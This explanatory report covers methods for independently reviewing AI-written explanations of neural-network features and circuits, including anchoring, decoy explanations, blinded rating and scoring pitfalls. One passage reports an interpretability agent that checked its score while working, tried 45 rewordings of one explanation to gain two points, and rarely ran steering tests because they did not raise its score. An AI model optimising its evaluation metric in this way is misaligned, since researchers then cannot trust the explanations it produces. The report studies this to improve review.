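# Independent review of AI-written explanations of neural networks: judging before seeing the AI's answer, and planting false explanations

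## How AI explanations of network components are made and reviewed

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers divide a network into components, parts small enough to study one at a time. Each component gets a short explanation of what it responds to or does, and language models now write most of these explanations. People check some of them, usually with the AI's explanation in view while they look at the evidence, and a plausible explanation is easy to accept. Independent review uses procedures that keep the checker's judgment separate from the AI's. The checker may form a hypothesis before reading the AI's explanation, work through a batch that includes planted false explanations, or rate explanations without knowing who or what wrote them. Medicine, airport security and forensic science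 have more experience with such procedures than interpretability research does.

### Neurons, attention heads and features

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at each layer. These numbers are the model's activations. A neuron is a single unit in a layer that outputs one number, large for some inputs and close to zero for others. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies more from those with high weights. Researchers name heads after what they seem to do, so a head that mostly copies from the token just before the current one is a "previous-token head".

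Such names can be imprecise even when experts chose them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested a head in the small model Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had described as a previous-token head. Over 150 texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Neurons are active for many unrelated things (Google DeepMind, 2024), although researchers once hoped that each would stand for one idea. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a very long list. If x is the activation, an encoder computes f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of x as W_dec f. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises having many nonzero entries in f, so typically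 fewer than 1% are nonzero for any input. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in the network's activity. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used one layer of Google's model Gemma-2-9b, where the autoencoder turned activations of 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features.

Sparse autoencoders can be much larger than that. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* collection, made for a fairly small model, includes autoencoders with up to about a million features at a single point in the network. Kim and colleagues timed three experts as they judged whether ready-made explanations fitted the features, and the experts averaged 45 to 56 seconds per feature. Checking a million features at 50 seconds each would take one person about seven working years. Writing the explanations from scratch would presumably take longer.

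### From activations to a scored explanation

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the usual pipeline. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature switched on. For each feature, they then showed a second language model, Llama 3.1 70b, forty short passages with the activating words marked and asked it for a concise description. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations were narrow and failed on weaker ones, while those based on passages from across the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful.

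A language model also scores the explanations, and two tests are common. In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and a mix of passages, then judges whether each passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the words the explanation describes. An explanation that names the right words but omits the context in which they activate the feature can therefore do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating items and its accuracy on non-activating items. Random guessing gives 0.5.

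These scores partly track human opinion. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted their passages, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. But a high score can also come from the way the test items are built. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The site had cropped its passages around the strongest activation, so the word with the strongest activation was nearly always in the middle. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and the rule's accuracy would drop to 0.880 if the false marks were scattered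 at random. There was little sign that the language models had used this shortcut, though very few items could have revealed it. The scores may well reflect how well the explanations fit, but a reader cannot confirm this from the scores alone.

People can also take the detection test. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators used explanations to tell texts that activated a feature from similar texts that did not. They averaged 43.67 correct out of 50 with the new method's explanations and 31 with Neuronpedia's, the kind most people will see when they look up a feature. The Neuronpedia result is poor, since guessing between two candidates would give about 25.

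### Agents and natural language autoencoders

The pipeline above gives the explainer a fixed set of evidence. Newer systems are agents, which are language models that choose and run their own experiments. Haklay and colleagues' agent repeatedly reads its latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses and picks the next experiments, averaging 14.2 tool calls per component. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), the agent tests each hypothesis on 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 matched passages that should not. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) investigates what activates the feature and also intervenes on it to find out how it affects the model's output.

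Running more experiments has not reliably produced better explanations. Haklay and colleagues found that their agent performed about as well as a single-pass system that received all its evidence at once. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne found failures in 38% of the explanations from Delphi, the software developed by Paulo and colleagues. Their own agent scored no better than Delphi. Agents also complicate review, because the explanation comes with supporting experiments chosen by the same agent that wrote it.

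Natural language autoencoders turn activations directly into text, without using features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build each one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes in an activation h and writes a few paragraphs z, and the reconstructor estimates h from z alone. Training reduces the squared distance between h and the estimate, and the finished systems recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The text is readable largely because both copies are first trained on ordinary summaries of text, and later training penalizes drifting away from that starting point.

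The texts contain false statements. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, recommends reading the output for recurring themes and confirming them in other ways. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a text can carry enough information to identify an activation and still wrongly describe what the activation does. The objective allows this. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became one on "mouse", and feeding the change back into the model altered the rhyme about half the time. The texts evidently capture something about what the model is doing, though it is hard to say how much any given sentence captures.

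### Reading the explanation first

Suppose a feature switches on for numbers written as fractions, and for nothing else. A reviewer gets eight passages, with the activating words in bold:

- add **1/2** cup of brown sugar and 2 eggs
- **3/4** teaspoon of salt
- stir in **1/4** cup of cream
- **2/3** cup of rice, rinsed
- simmer until the sauce is down by **1/3**
- sift 200 grams of flour with **1/2** teaspoon of soda
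- a **1/2** inch drill bit
- the motion needs a **2/3** majority

The AI explanation is "quantities in cooking recipes". A reviewer who has read it finds support in most of the passages, since six of the eight are about cooking. The drill bit and the vote look like noise, which is reasonable to think, since real features are noisy. The feature did not activate on the 2 eggs or the 200 grams, which are also quantities in recipes. This refutes the explanation, but a reader looking for confirmation has little reason to study unmarked words. A reviewer who has only the passages must instead find something that all the bold words share, and the drill bit is the most useful line for that.

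The automatic scores would probably not help. In a detection test, the scorer would accept the six cooking passages, miss the other two, and correctly reject nearly all the random passages, because few of them are recipes. Its balanced accuracy would be about (0.75 + 1)/2, or 0.875. The research group EleutherAI noted in its 2024 account of the pipeline that random counterexamples do little to expose an explanation that is too broad.

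Kim and colleagues saw something similar with real features. Two of their three experts regularly formed a hypothesis from the passages before reading the AI's phrases. The third read the AI's phrases first and later reversed three labels. For one feature, the AI's phrase was the word "missing". The expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and marked the explanation as inadequate. On a second look, the expert noticed that wordings such as "citation omitted" fitted it. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring and recommend that review software show the evidence first.

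The evidence is weak because it comes from only three experts, who chose their own reading order. It is also surprising that the anchored expert rejected good explanations, since the usual worry is about accepting bad ones. The procedure may explain this. Only explanations that an expert rejected went on to a closer inspection, so a wrongly accepted one was much less likely to be discovered.

### Automation bias, anchoring and taking good advice

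Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants, in fields from medicine to hiring. They distinguish errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong suggestion, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Approving the wrong explanation "quantities in cooking recipes" would be an error of commission. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow the machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A reviewer who approves the recipe explanation without getting as far as the drill bit shows the weak form, and one who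 sees the drill bit and still approves shows the strong form.

Anchoring occurs when an answer someone has already seen influences their later judgment. The answer can come from a colleague as well as a machine, and it can influence even a reviewer who checks every passage carefully. Telling reviewers to check more is therefore a natural response to weak automation bias, but it is doubtful that this would reduce anchoring. Changing the order in which they read the material is more likely to help.

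Agreeing with an AI's explanation doesn't prove that a reviewer was anchored by it. Suppose four in five of an AI's explanations are correct. Before reading any passages, a sensible reviewer then starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a given explanation is correct. If the passages contain mismatches that are ten times likelier when the explanation is false, the odds fall to 4 to 10, a probability of about 29%, and the reviewer should reject it. This reviewer has given the AI's record its full weight and still caught the error. An anchored reviewer in effect counts the AI's opinion twice, by also letting the explanation shape how they read the passages, and dismisses most of the mismatches as noise. If the mismatches seem only twice as likely under a false explanation, the odds fall only to 4 to 2, and the reviewer accepts the explanation.

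An observer can't tell the two reviewers apart when the explanation is correct. This is why the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed most often measured automation bias as agreement with *incorrect* recommendations. But three of the studies found no automation bias and suggested instead that people followed advice that fit what they already believed.

### Three ways to keep the judgment independent

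In independent-first review, the reviewer sees only the raw evidence, writes down a hypothesis, and then opens the AI explanation and compares the two. This guards against anchoring on the AI's answer. Writing the hypothesis down matters because an unwritten one is easy to adjust after seeing that answer. But judging first also has drawbacks. In one medical study that Romeo and Conti describe, showing the AI's advice first improved overall accuracy, though it also made people more likely to follow the advice when it was wrong. People who judged first sometimes stuck to their own answer, or came to trust the AI too much after its answer matched theirs.

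To guard against routine acceptance, the organiser of a review mixes in decoys, which are deliberately false explanations. The reviewer knows that some explanations are decoys but not which ones. A reviewer who has started approving everything will approve the decoys too, and the organiser can count these approvals. The more closely the decoys resemble real errors, the better the organiser can judge from this count how often the reviewer misses real errors.

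In the third design, withheld-label comparison, reviewers rate explanations without knowing which model, method or person produced each one, to keep the source's reputation from influencing them. Labels can shift judgments in either direction. In one study in Romeo and Conti's review, radiologists rated advice as lower quality when it was labelled as AI advice, but still relied on it. In another, people playing a money game relied more on advice labelled as AI advice, even when it contradicted what they could see. Hiding the label doesn't reduce anchoring, because reviewers still see the explanation. A review can use all three designs at once.

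### Catch rate and false alarm rate

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes judging an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice that something is wrong. Judging a reviewer in a similar way requires two numbers. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 explanations, 20 decoys and 80 true ones.

| | Explanation is false | Explanation is true |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects it | 14 | 8 |
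| Reviewer accepts it | 6 | 72 |

The catch rate is the share of false explanations that the reviewer rejects, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of true explanations that the reviewer rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%.

A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything gets 100% on both. A reviewer who tosses a coin gets about 50% on both. The gap between the two rates is zero for both of these reviewers and 60 percentage points for the reviewer in the table. Balanced accuracy equals one half plus half the gap, so it is 0.80 for the reviewer in the table and 0.5 for the other two.

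How often a rejection is correct also depends on prevalence, the share of all explanations that are false. With the same two rates and 1,000 explanations of which only 20 are false, the reviewer would catch 14 false ones and wrongly reject 98 of the 980 true ones, so seven out of eight rejections would be mistakes.

Kim and colleagues found this trade-off when they compared their experts with a simple rule that accepted or rejected explanations by their automatic scores. Some features had no coherent pattern, so no explanation of them could be right. The rule accepted explanations for 58% of these features, while the experts correctly identified between 67% and 87% of them. But the experts also rejected between 25% and 45% of the good explanations, compared with 16% for the rule. The experts' figures include labels that a classifier extended from the features they had inspected to the rest.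 Whether the experts did better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

Those percentages depend on a reference set of 233 features, which one of the researchers labelled in about eight hours, consulting a language model's reasons before settling each label. An organiser can be fairly sure that a deliberately falsified explanation is false, but real features have no answer key, so someone has to judge which explanations belong in the table's "true" column. If a false explanation is listed there by mistake, a reviewer who correctly rejects it will be marked as raising a false alarm.

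## Comparing explanations that people and AI agents reached separately

Real features have no known correct explanations to check against, so researchers often compare an AI explanation with one that a person wrote. Agreement is good evidence for both explanations if neither was copied from the other. Suppose a person and an AI system each explain 70% of features correctly, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer one time in five. If they work separately, they agree on about 51% of features, and 96% of the explanations they agree on are correct. If the AI system instead repeats the person's answer half the time, they agree on 75% of features, but only 79% of the shared explanations are correct. If it always repeats the person's answer, they always agree, and 70% of the shared explanations are correct, the same as for the person alone.

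Disagreement is harder to read. Either side may be wrong, or both, and sometimes the fault lies in the test that compares them.

### Twenty-seven features explained three ways

Parkhamchuk and Payne wanted to know why their agent scored no better than the simpler Delphi pipeline. The agent might have been weak, or there might have been a limit on how high any explanation could score. To find out, they asked interpretability experts to explain features from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B model. The experts worked in Neuronpedia, where they could test new text and steer the model by turning a feature up or down while it wrote. Claude Haiku 4.5, the language model that had written the AI explanations, then scored the explanations from the experts, the agent and Delphi on the same 27 features.

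| Measure | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The embedding test turns explanations and passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then checks whether the explanation is closer to the passages that activate the feature than to those that don't. The experts scored only 1.6 points below Delphi on this test, compared with 27 points below on detection and 20 on fuzzing. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from the two tests in which Haiku had to apply an explanation as a rule.

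Parkhamchuk and Payne nevertheless consider the experts' explanations better. The two researchers wanted an explanation to cover most of a feature's activations, fit into a sentence or two, hold up in edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any effect on the model's output. The experts wrote with these criteria in mind. The agent could check its score as it worked, and on one feature it tried 45 rewordings to gain two points. Each side did best by the standard it was aiming for, so the comparison is less informative than it looks. The researchers' judgment also rests on their own reading, since they report no ratings from judges who didn't know which explanations were human.

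The researchers take the results as weak evidence that the features themselves, rather than the method of explaining them, limit how well they can be explained. Two of their other findings cast doubt on whether such a limit exists.

A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the highest achievable score. The experts also scored about 20 points below Delphi on the five features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activation. These are the cleanest features in the set, so messiness can't explain the experts' low scores on them.

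### The "so far" feature

Delphi explained one feature as "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation, that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

Any passage that contains "so far" fits both explanations, so a scorer that applied the expert's version correctly would accept every passage that Delphi's version accepts. It could score lower only by accepting more non-activating passages. If the scores are balanced accuracies, Delphi's 97.5% means that it missed at most 5% of the activating passages. To miss no more than that with the expert's version and still score 59%, the scorer would have to accept about 77% of the non-activating passages, since (0.95 + 0.23)/2 = 0.59. Far fewer than 77% of ordinary passages contain "thus far" or "to date". Haiku must have misapplied the expert's explanation,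 and Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the explanation's qualifications caused the error. A person could check this by applying both explanations to the same passages.

Other evidence supports the expert's explanation. Neuronpedia lists the next tokens that each feature makes more likely. For this feature, the list starts with "date" and "far" and includes "bisher", German for "so far". Delphi's explanation gives no reason to expect "date".

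The expert's wording also suggests that the feature may reflect a prediction that "far" comes next, a possibility missing from both explanations. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations on "so" can't depend on the "far" that follows. If the feature is active on "so", it can't be a response to the whole phrase, which makes prediction more likely.

Two more features show similar problems with the scorer. The expert wrote that one anticipates a next token related to applications. This explanation scored 55% on detection, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of features are better explained by their effect on the output, and that automated methods get all of these wrong. Their agent could steer the model to find such effects but rarely did, because the results didn't raise its score. The expert's explanation of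 the other feature, grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, held up in manual testing but scored 30.5%. A useless explanation would score about 50%, so Haiku may have applied this one backwards.

These cases are good reason not to treat a low score as a refutation, but they don't show that the experts were right about the other 24 features.

### Whether the experts had already seen an AI explanation

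Neuronpedia's feature pages show an AI explanation at the top left, according to the site's guide, *SAE Features*. Parkhamchuk and Payne's overview of their study doesn't mention hiding this explanation from the experts. On the page for the "so far" feature, GPT-4o mini's explanation is "phrases emphasizing continuity or progression in narratives". The expert's account looks nothing like this, so there is no sign of anchoring for that feature, though it remains possible for the others.

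The experts' explanations therefore can't count as independent of AI. The direction of any influence is also unclear, because the explanation on the page came from neither Delphi nor the agent. It could have drawn an expert towards Delphi's answer if it was good, or away from it if it was vague. Hiding the explanation until the expert had saved a hypothesis would have prevented the problem.

A search found no study in which interpretability reviewers had to commit to a hypothesis before seeing an AI explanation. The two experts in Kim and colleagues' study who worked in that order did so by choice. Several other designs come close:

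- In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image models, 21 participants started by naming the concept behind each of two features from five example images. They then predicted where the features would be active in ten more images. The two features took them 25 minutes on average.
- *C²R* (2026) gave human annotators the same activating examples as the language model that wrote explanations.
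- *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that several people write their own explanations and that researchers measure how well these agree with each other and with the machine's. It doesn't ask for the machine's explanation to stay hidden until they finish.

All three can produce a separate human hypothesis. No one in interpretability has tested what a reviewer does after opening the AI's explanation, or whether writing something down first helps.

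### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested whether an agent would reach the same explanations that people had already published. These explanations described circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some of its attention heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output. The researchers used six circuits, ranging from 8 heads for completing acronyms to 64 for tracking which object is in which box.

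The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. It received 20 example prompts and a list of components, but not their published roles. For each component, it could inspect the attention patterns and the tokens that the component's output favoured. It could also use activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from a different prompt and measures how the prediction changes. Claude then grouped the components by function. GPT-5 read each explanation and picked the best match among the original researchers' descriptions.

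The agent did fairly well, though it usually fell short of a perfect match. But the matching test is lenient. The circuit that compares years has only two groups, so a random choice would be right half the time. The other circuits have three to seven groups. A match also means only that an explanation is closer to one published description than to the others.

Some of the disagreements came from problems with the published labels. The agent's experiments on the supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M didn't consistently show the expected pattern, so the researchers ran the 150-text test that gave the 42% figure. That result is evidence against the label as a general description, but it is weaker evidence against the original study, which examined the head on sentences about giving rather than on general text. A head with no preference for the previous token would also score far below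 42% in a long passage.

The researchers also retested 40 heads in the box-tracking circuit that were labelled "value fetcher", meaning that they find the correct object and copy it to the output. Over 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time, with rates ranging from 2% to 90%. One head's output favoured a wrong object in 66% of cases. Activation patching supported the label better. Replacing a head's output noticeably helped the correct answer in at most 18% of cases for any head, so few of the heads were regularly working against it. An agent that accurately described the heads that don't fit the label would still lose marks in a comparison that treated the published label as correct.

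### What the model already knew

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the Mary-and-John circuit, without letting it run experiments or use the web. Claude correctly placed all 16 heads from five of the circuit's six groups, and wrongly added two heads to one of those groups. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude's knowledge hadn't been obvious from its work as the agent, because it never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations didn't use the published terms, and it didn't reproduce the published answer perfectly.

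For this circuit, agreement between the agent and the original researchers is much weaker evidence than it seems. Leaving the human answer out of the prompt doesn't make the agent independent if the answer was in its training data. An agent can also reach the answer by informed guessing. Claude said it didn't know the box-tracking circuit, but it still outlined an algorithm much like the published one. There are so few plausible ways to do the task that an agent can agree with the experts without learning anything from its experiments.

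To find out whether Claude used its experimental results at all, the researchers corrupted them. They shuffled each result and mixed it with the original:

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

The agent saw the true results at α = 0 and only shuffled ones at α = 1. Its accuracy changed little up to about α = 0.7 and then dropped substantially, so memory alone can't explain its performance. Good accuracy under moderate noise could come from memory or from careful reading of the evidence. For example, if a head gives 82% of its attention to the correct name and 2% to each of nine other words, the results at α = 0.7 show 26% for the correct name and 58% for some random word. One such result is misleading, but over ten prompts the false peak falls on different words while the correct name stays at 26%, and a capable model could notice that.

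A cleaner solution is to use circuits that the model can't have read about. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small networks trained to follow known programs, so the correct roles were known from the programs. They left out the Mary-and-John task because of the memorisation problem. They also tested an addition circuit in Llama-3-8B that other researchers had published after the tested models' reported training cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described eight of its ten components, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. Gemini had the highest description score on the small networks, so good performance on artificial circuits may not carry over to natural ones, though ten components are too few to support a firm conclusion.

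Khan and colleagues also required their agent to form and test a hypothesis before it saw the list of possible role labels. This precaution resembles independent-first review, with the agent as the reviewer.

### Doing without the human answer

Human explanations are slow to produce and sometimes wrong, and famous ones may be in the training data. This makes a reasonable case for dropping them and testing explanations on the model itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes several causal tests. Necessity measures how much performance falls when researchers disable a component:

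necessity = 1 − (performance without the component / normal performance)

Necessity measures the fraction of performance lost when a component is disabled. If a model completes 90% of sentences correctly, but only 30% with a head disabled, the head's necessity is about 0.67. Sufficiency measures how much performance remains when only the chosen components work normally. Specificity compares an intervention's effect on the target behaviour with its effects on other behaviours. In an interchange test, researchers swap a component's activity between two inputs and check whether the output changes accordingly.

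Agents don't always run such tests unprompted. When Khan and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code 31 circuits without requiring a procedure, it intervened on the model for only 15 of them, and for four it never loaded the model. Removing the validation stage from their own agent lowered the share of tasks it identified correctly by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the underlying model.

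However, causal tests are seriously limited as a replacement for human judgment. Tests of necessity and sufficiency measure whether a component matters, so two rival explanations of the same attention head would receive the same score. An intervention can decide between them only if they predict different results.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it copies (OV). The researchers swap each set separately and compare the next-token probabilities before and after, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The distance between two heads is then

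distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

A good grouping puts heads that are close to each other in the same group. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The score (b − a)/max(a, b) is close to 1 for a head that fits its group well and negative for one that would fit better in another group.

Across five circuits, average scores ranged from −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings and from −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's groupings. The original researchers' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to match the researchers' more closely. In the fifth, a grouping's score and its similarity to the researchers' grouping were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

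The measure doesn't assess the wording of an explanation, so an agent that groups every head correctly gets the same score even if it describes every group wrongly. The measure also applies only to attention heads, and only where several share a function. It still depends on human judgment, since the main evidence that it works is its agreement with groupings made by people. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept, which seems right. It could help people choose among several runs of an agent, but a good score isn't enough reason to accept an explanation.

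### Settling a disagreement

When a person and an AI system disagree, reviewers can test the two explanations by writing down what each one predicts, finding inputs on which the predictions differ, and running those inputs through the model being explained. This is a better way to choose between them than relying on the person's seniority or the AI's score.

For the "so far" feature, new passages containing "thus far" and "to date" would help decide between the two explanations. If the feature is active on them, Delphi's explanation is too narrow, and if not, the expert's is too broad. Other inputs could show that both need rewriting. Both explanations predict activation on "the village is so far from the coast", where the phrase refers to distance. If the feature stays off, it probably responds to the meaning "up to now". Activation on a sentence cut short after "so", such as "the team has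 won every match so", would support the reading that the feature reflects a prediction of "far".

The passages should be new to both sides, because an explanation tends to fit the examples its author worked from. They should also be difficult. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* looks for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, since these better expose explanations that are too broad. The human test in *SAEExplainer*, a choice between two similar texts, would work well for disputes. Each rival explanation would be tested on the same pairs, and people should handle a qualified sentence better than Haiku did.

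Claims about a feature's effect on the model's output need a different test. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), three graduate students read a feature's description and chose which of three sets of generated texts it matched. One set came from amplifying that feature, and the other two from amplifying different features. Reviewers could use the same test to check the expert's claim that a feature anticipates words related to applications. Delphi's explanation of that feature is about the input, so testing it would require separate passages. If both explanations pass, the final explanation should include both.

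## Rating explanations with their source hidden

Parkhamchuk and Payne preferred their experts' explanations to the AI's, but they knew which ones the experts had written. Hiding the source of each explanation would have prevented that knowledge from influencing their judgment, whether through loyalty to their own method, trust in a famous model or a general distrust of machines.

Some of that trust is reasonable. If one system's explanations have been right 90% of the time and another's 60%, a reviewer deciding whether to accept a single explanation should use that information, which requires knowing the source. But if the aim is to compare the two systems, reviewers who know the source may rate the better-known system higher because of its reputation, and those ratings would then seem to confirm the reputation. Hiding the source is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for routinely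 approving explanations.

A false explanation can still sound plausible when its source is hidden. *SAEExplainer* includes a feature that Neuronpedia explains as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". The feature didn't activate at all on a passage that a language model wrote to match this explanation, about a button in an HTML template. It activated strongly on a passage about the programming language Dart, written to match the explanation from the paper's new method. The method's developers chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often Neuronpedia is wrong. But even with the source hidden, a rater who had only the text of Neuronpedia's explanation would have no reason to reject it.

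Independent raters can also agree while judging the wrong thing. For *From Input to Output*, two annotators rated explanations of 40 features without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. Their pass-or-fail decisions matched on 92.5% of the features. This is good agreement, but the annotators were rating plausibility, so an explanation like "coding syntax" might well have passed.

### The Gated SAE study

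In an early blinded study in interpretability, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could interpret features from "gated" sparse autoencoders as easily as features from standard ones. Standard sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty on nonzero entries, which also makes the remaining entries too small. Gated ones reduce this problem by computing whether a feature is on separately from how strongly it is on.

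Five raters judged 150 features from the model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. Each rater was a co-author of the paper or a colleague with experience of such features, so some had a stake in the result. They saw the features in random order, without being told which kind of autoencoder, which layer or which part of the layer each came from. Because of a debugging problem, however, they rated one group of Gemma features separately and knew which part of the layer those came from. The raters had no AI explanations to judge. They looked at what activated each feature, wrote an explanation if they could find one, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable.

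With "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that the two kinds were comparably interpretable, but couldn't say whether either was better. This seems right, because the data are consistent with both no difference and a modest advantage for the gated features.

The study's best idea was probably to have each rater judge both kinds of feature from every location in the model, so that a generous rater raised both scores equally. This mattered because there was some evidence that the raters had different standards. When the researchers broke the results down by location, gated features scored 0.40 higher than standard ones on the outputs of the layers that contain the neurons, and about the same elsewhere. That difference could be real, but it came from one of several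 breakdowns and needs confirming on a new sample.

The paper calls the study double-blind, which usually means that the people running a test also don't know which item is which, but it describes only what was hidden from the raters. The raters may still have been able to recognize some gated features, because a gated autoencoder can cut off weak activations. If their screens showed how often each activation strength occurred, a rater who had helped design the method could have recognized a gated feature by a gap just above zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues don't report asking the raters to guess which features were gated.

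### One hundred features in pictures

An explanation can also be a set of images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared three ways of generating pictures that activate a feature in the vision model DINOv3:

- MACO adjusts the pixels of an image until the feature activates strongly.
- DiffExplainer searches for a prompt that makes an image generator produce activating pictures.
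- EnergyDPS, the researchers' own method, steers an image generator towards the feature at each step as it turns random noise into a picture.

The researchers tuned the methods to activate the features about equally strongly, so that no method could score well by producing attractive pictures unrelated to the feature. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, then rated the results for 100 randomly chosen features. For each feature and method, a rater saw a grid of four images without the method's name or the feature's number. The rater wrote a short description of what the images had in common and gave a score from 1 (no visible shared concept, or images too unclear to tell) to 4 (a very clear concept, strongly supported by informative images).

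| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, which is the study's strongest result, but they disagreed about almost everything else. Person 1 saw little difference between EnergyDPS and MACO, while Person 3 must have given MACO the lowest possible score on at least 98 of the 100 features.

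The paper's main table gives average human ratings of 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS, but these match the averages of only the first three people. With all four included, the averages are 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, so MACO scores higher than DiffExplainer, and EnergyDPS still scores much higher than both.

Some of EnergyDPS's advantage may come from picture quality. The scale combines how recognisable the concept is with how informative the image is, and EnergyDPS uses an image generator trained to produce natural-looking pictures. The raters also saw only generated images, so the study can't show whether EnergyDPS explains a feature better than real photographs that activate it.

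Raters may also have been able to tell which method made an image even with the labels hidden. Zhou and colleagues note that images made by MACO's approach often contain visible high-frequency artifacts, or fine-grained visual noise. A rater who knew the methods could have recognised these at a glance. Person 3's scores are what one would expect from either a rater who recognised MACO and disliked it or one who couldn't see anything in noisy images. The study reports no check that would distinguish between these explanations.

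### Measuring agreement between descriptions

Zhou and colleagues also measured how similar the raters' descriptions were. They used CLIP, a model that represents texts and images as lists of numbers, to turn each description into a vector e, and they used the rater's score w as its weight. In its usual form, a weighted variance starts from the weighted average m of the descriptions and measures how far they spread around it:

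m = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

variance = Σ wᵢ‖eᵢ − m‖² / Σ wᵢ

Suppose two of three raters write the same description and the third writes an unrelated one, whose vector is at right angles to theirs. If all the vectors have length 1 and all three raters give the same score, the variance is 0.44. If the third rater gives a score of 1 and the others give 4, the variance falls to 0.20. The weighting makes sense, since a rater who sees no clear concept is largely guessing at the description. But it also lets confident raters outweigh a doubtful one who is right.

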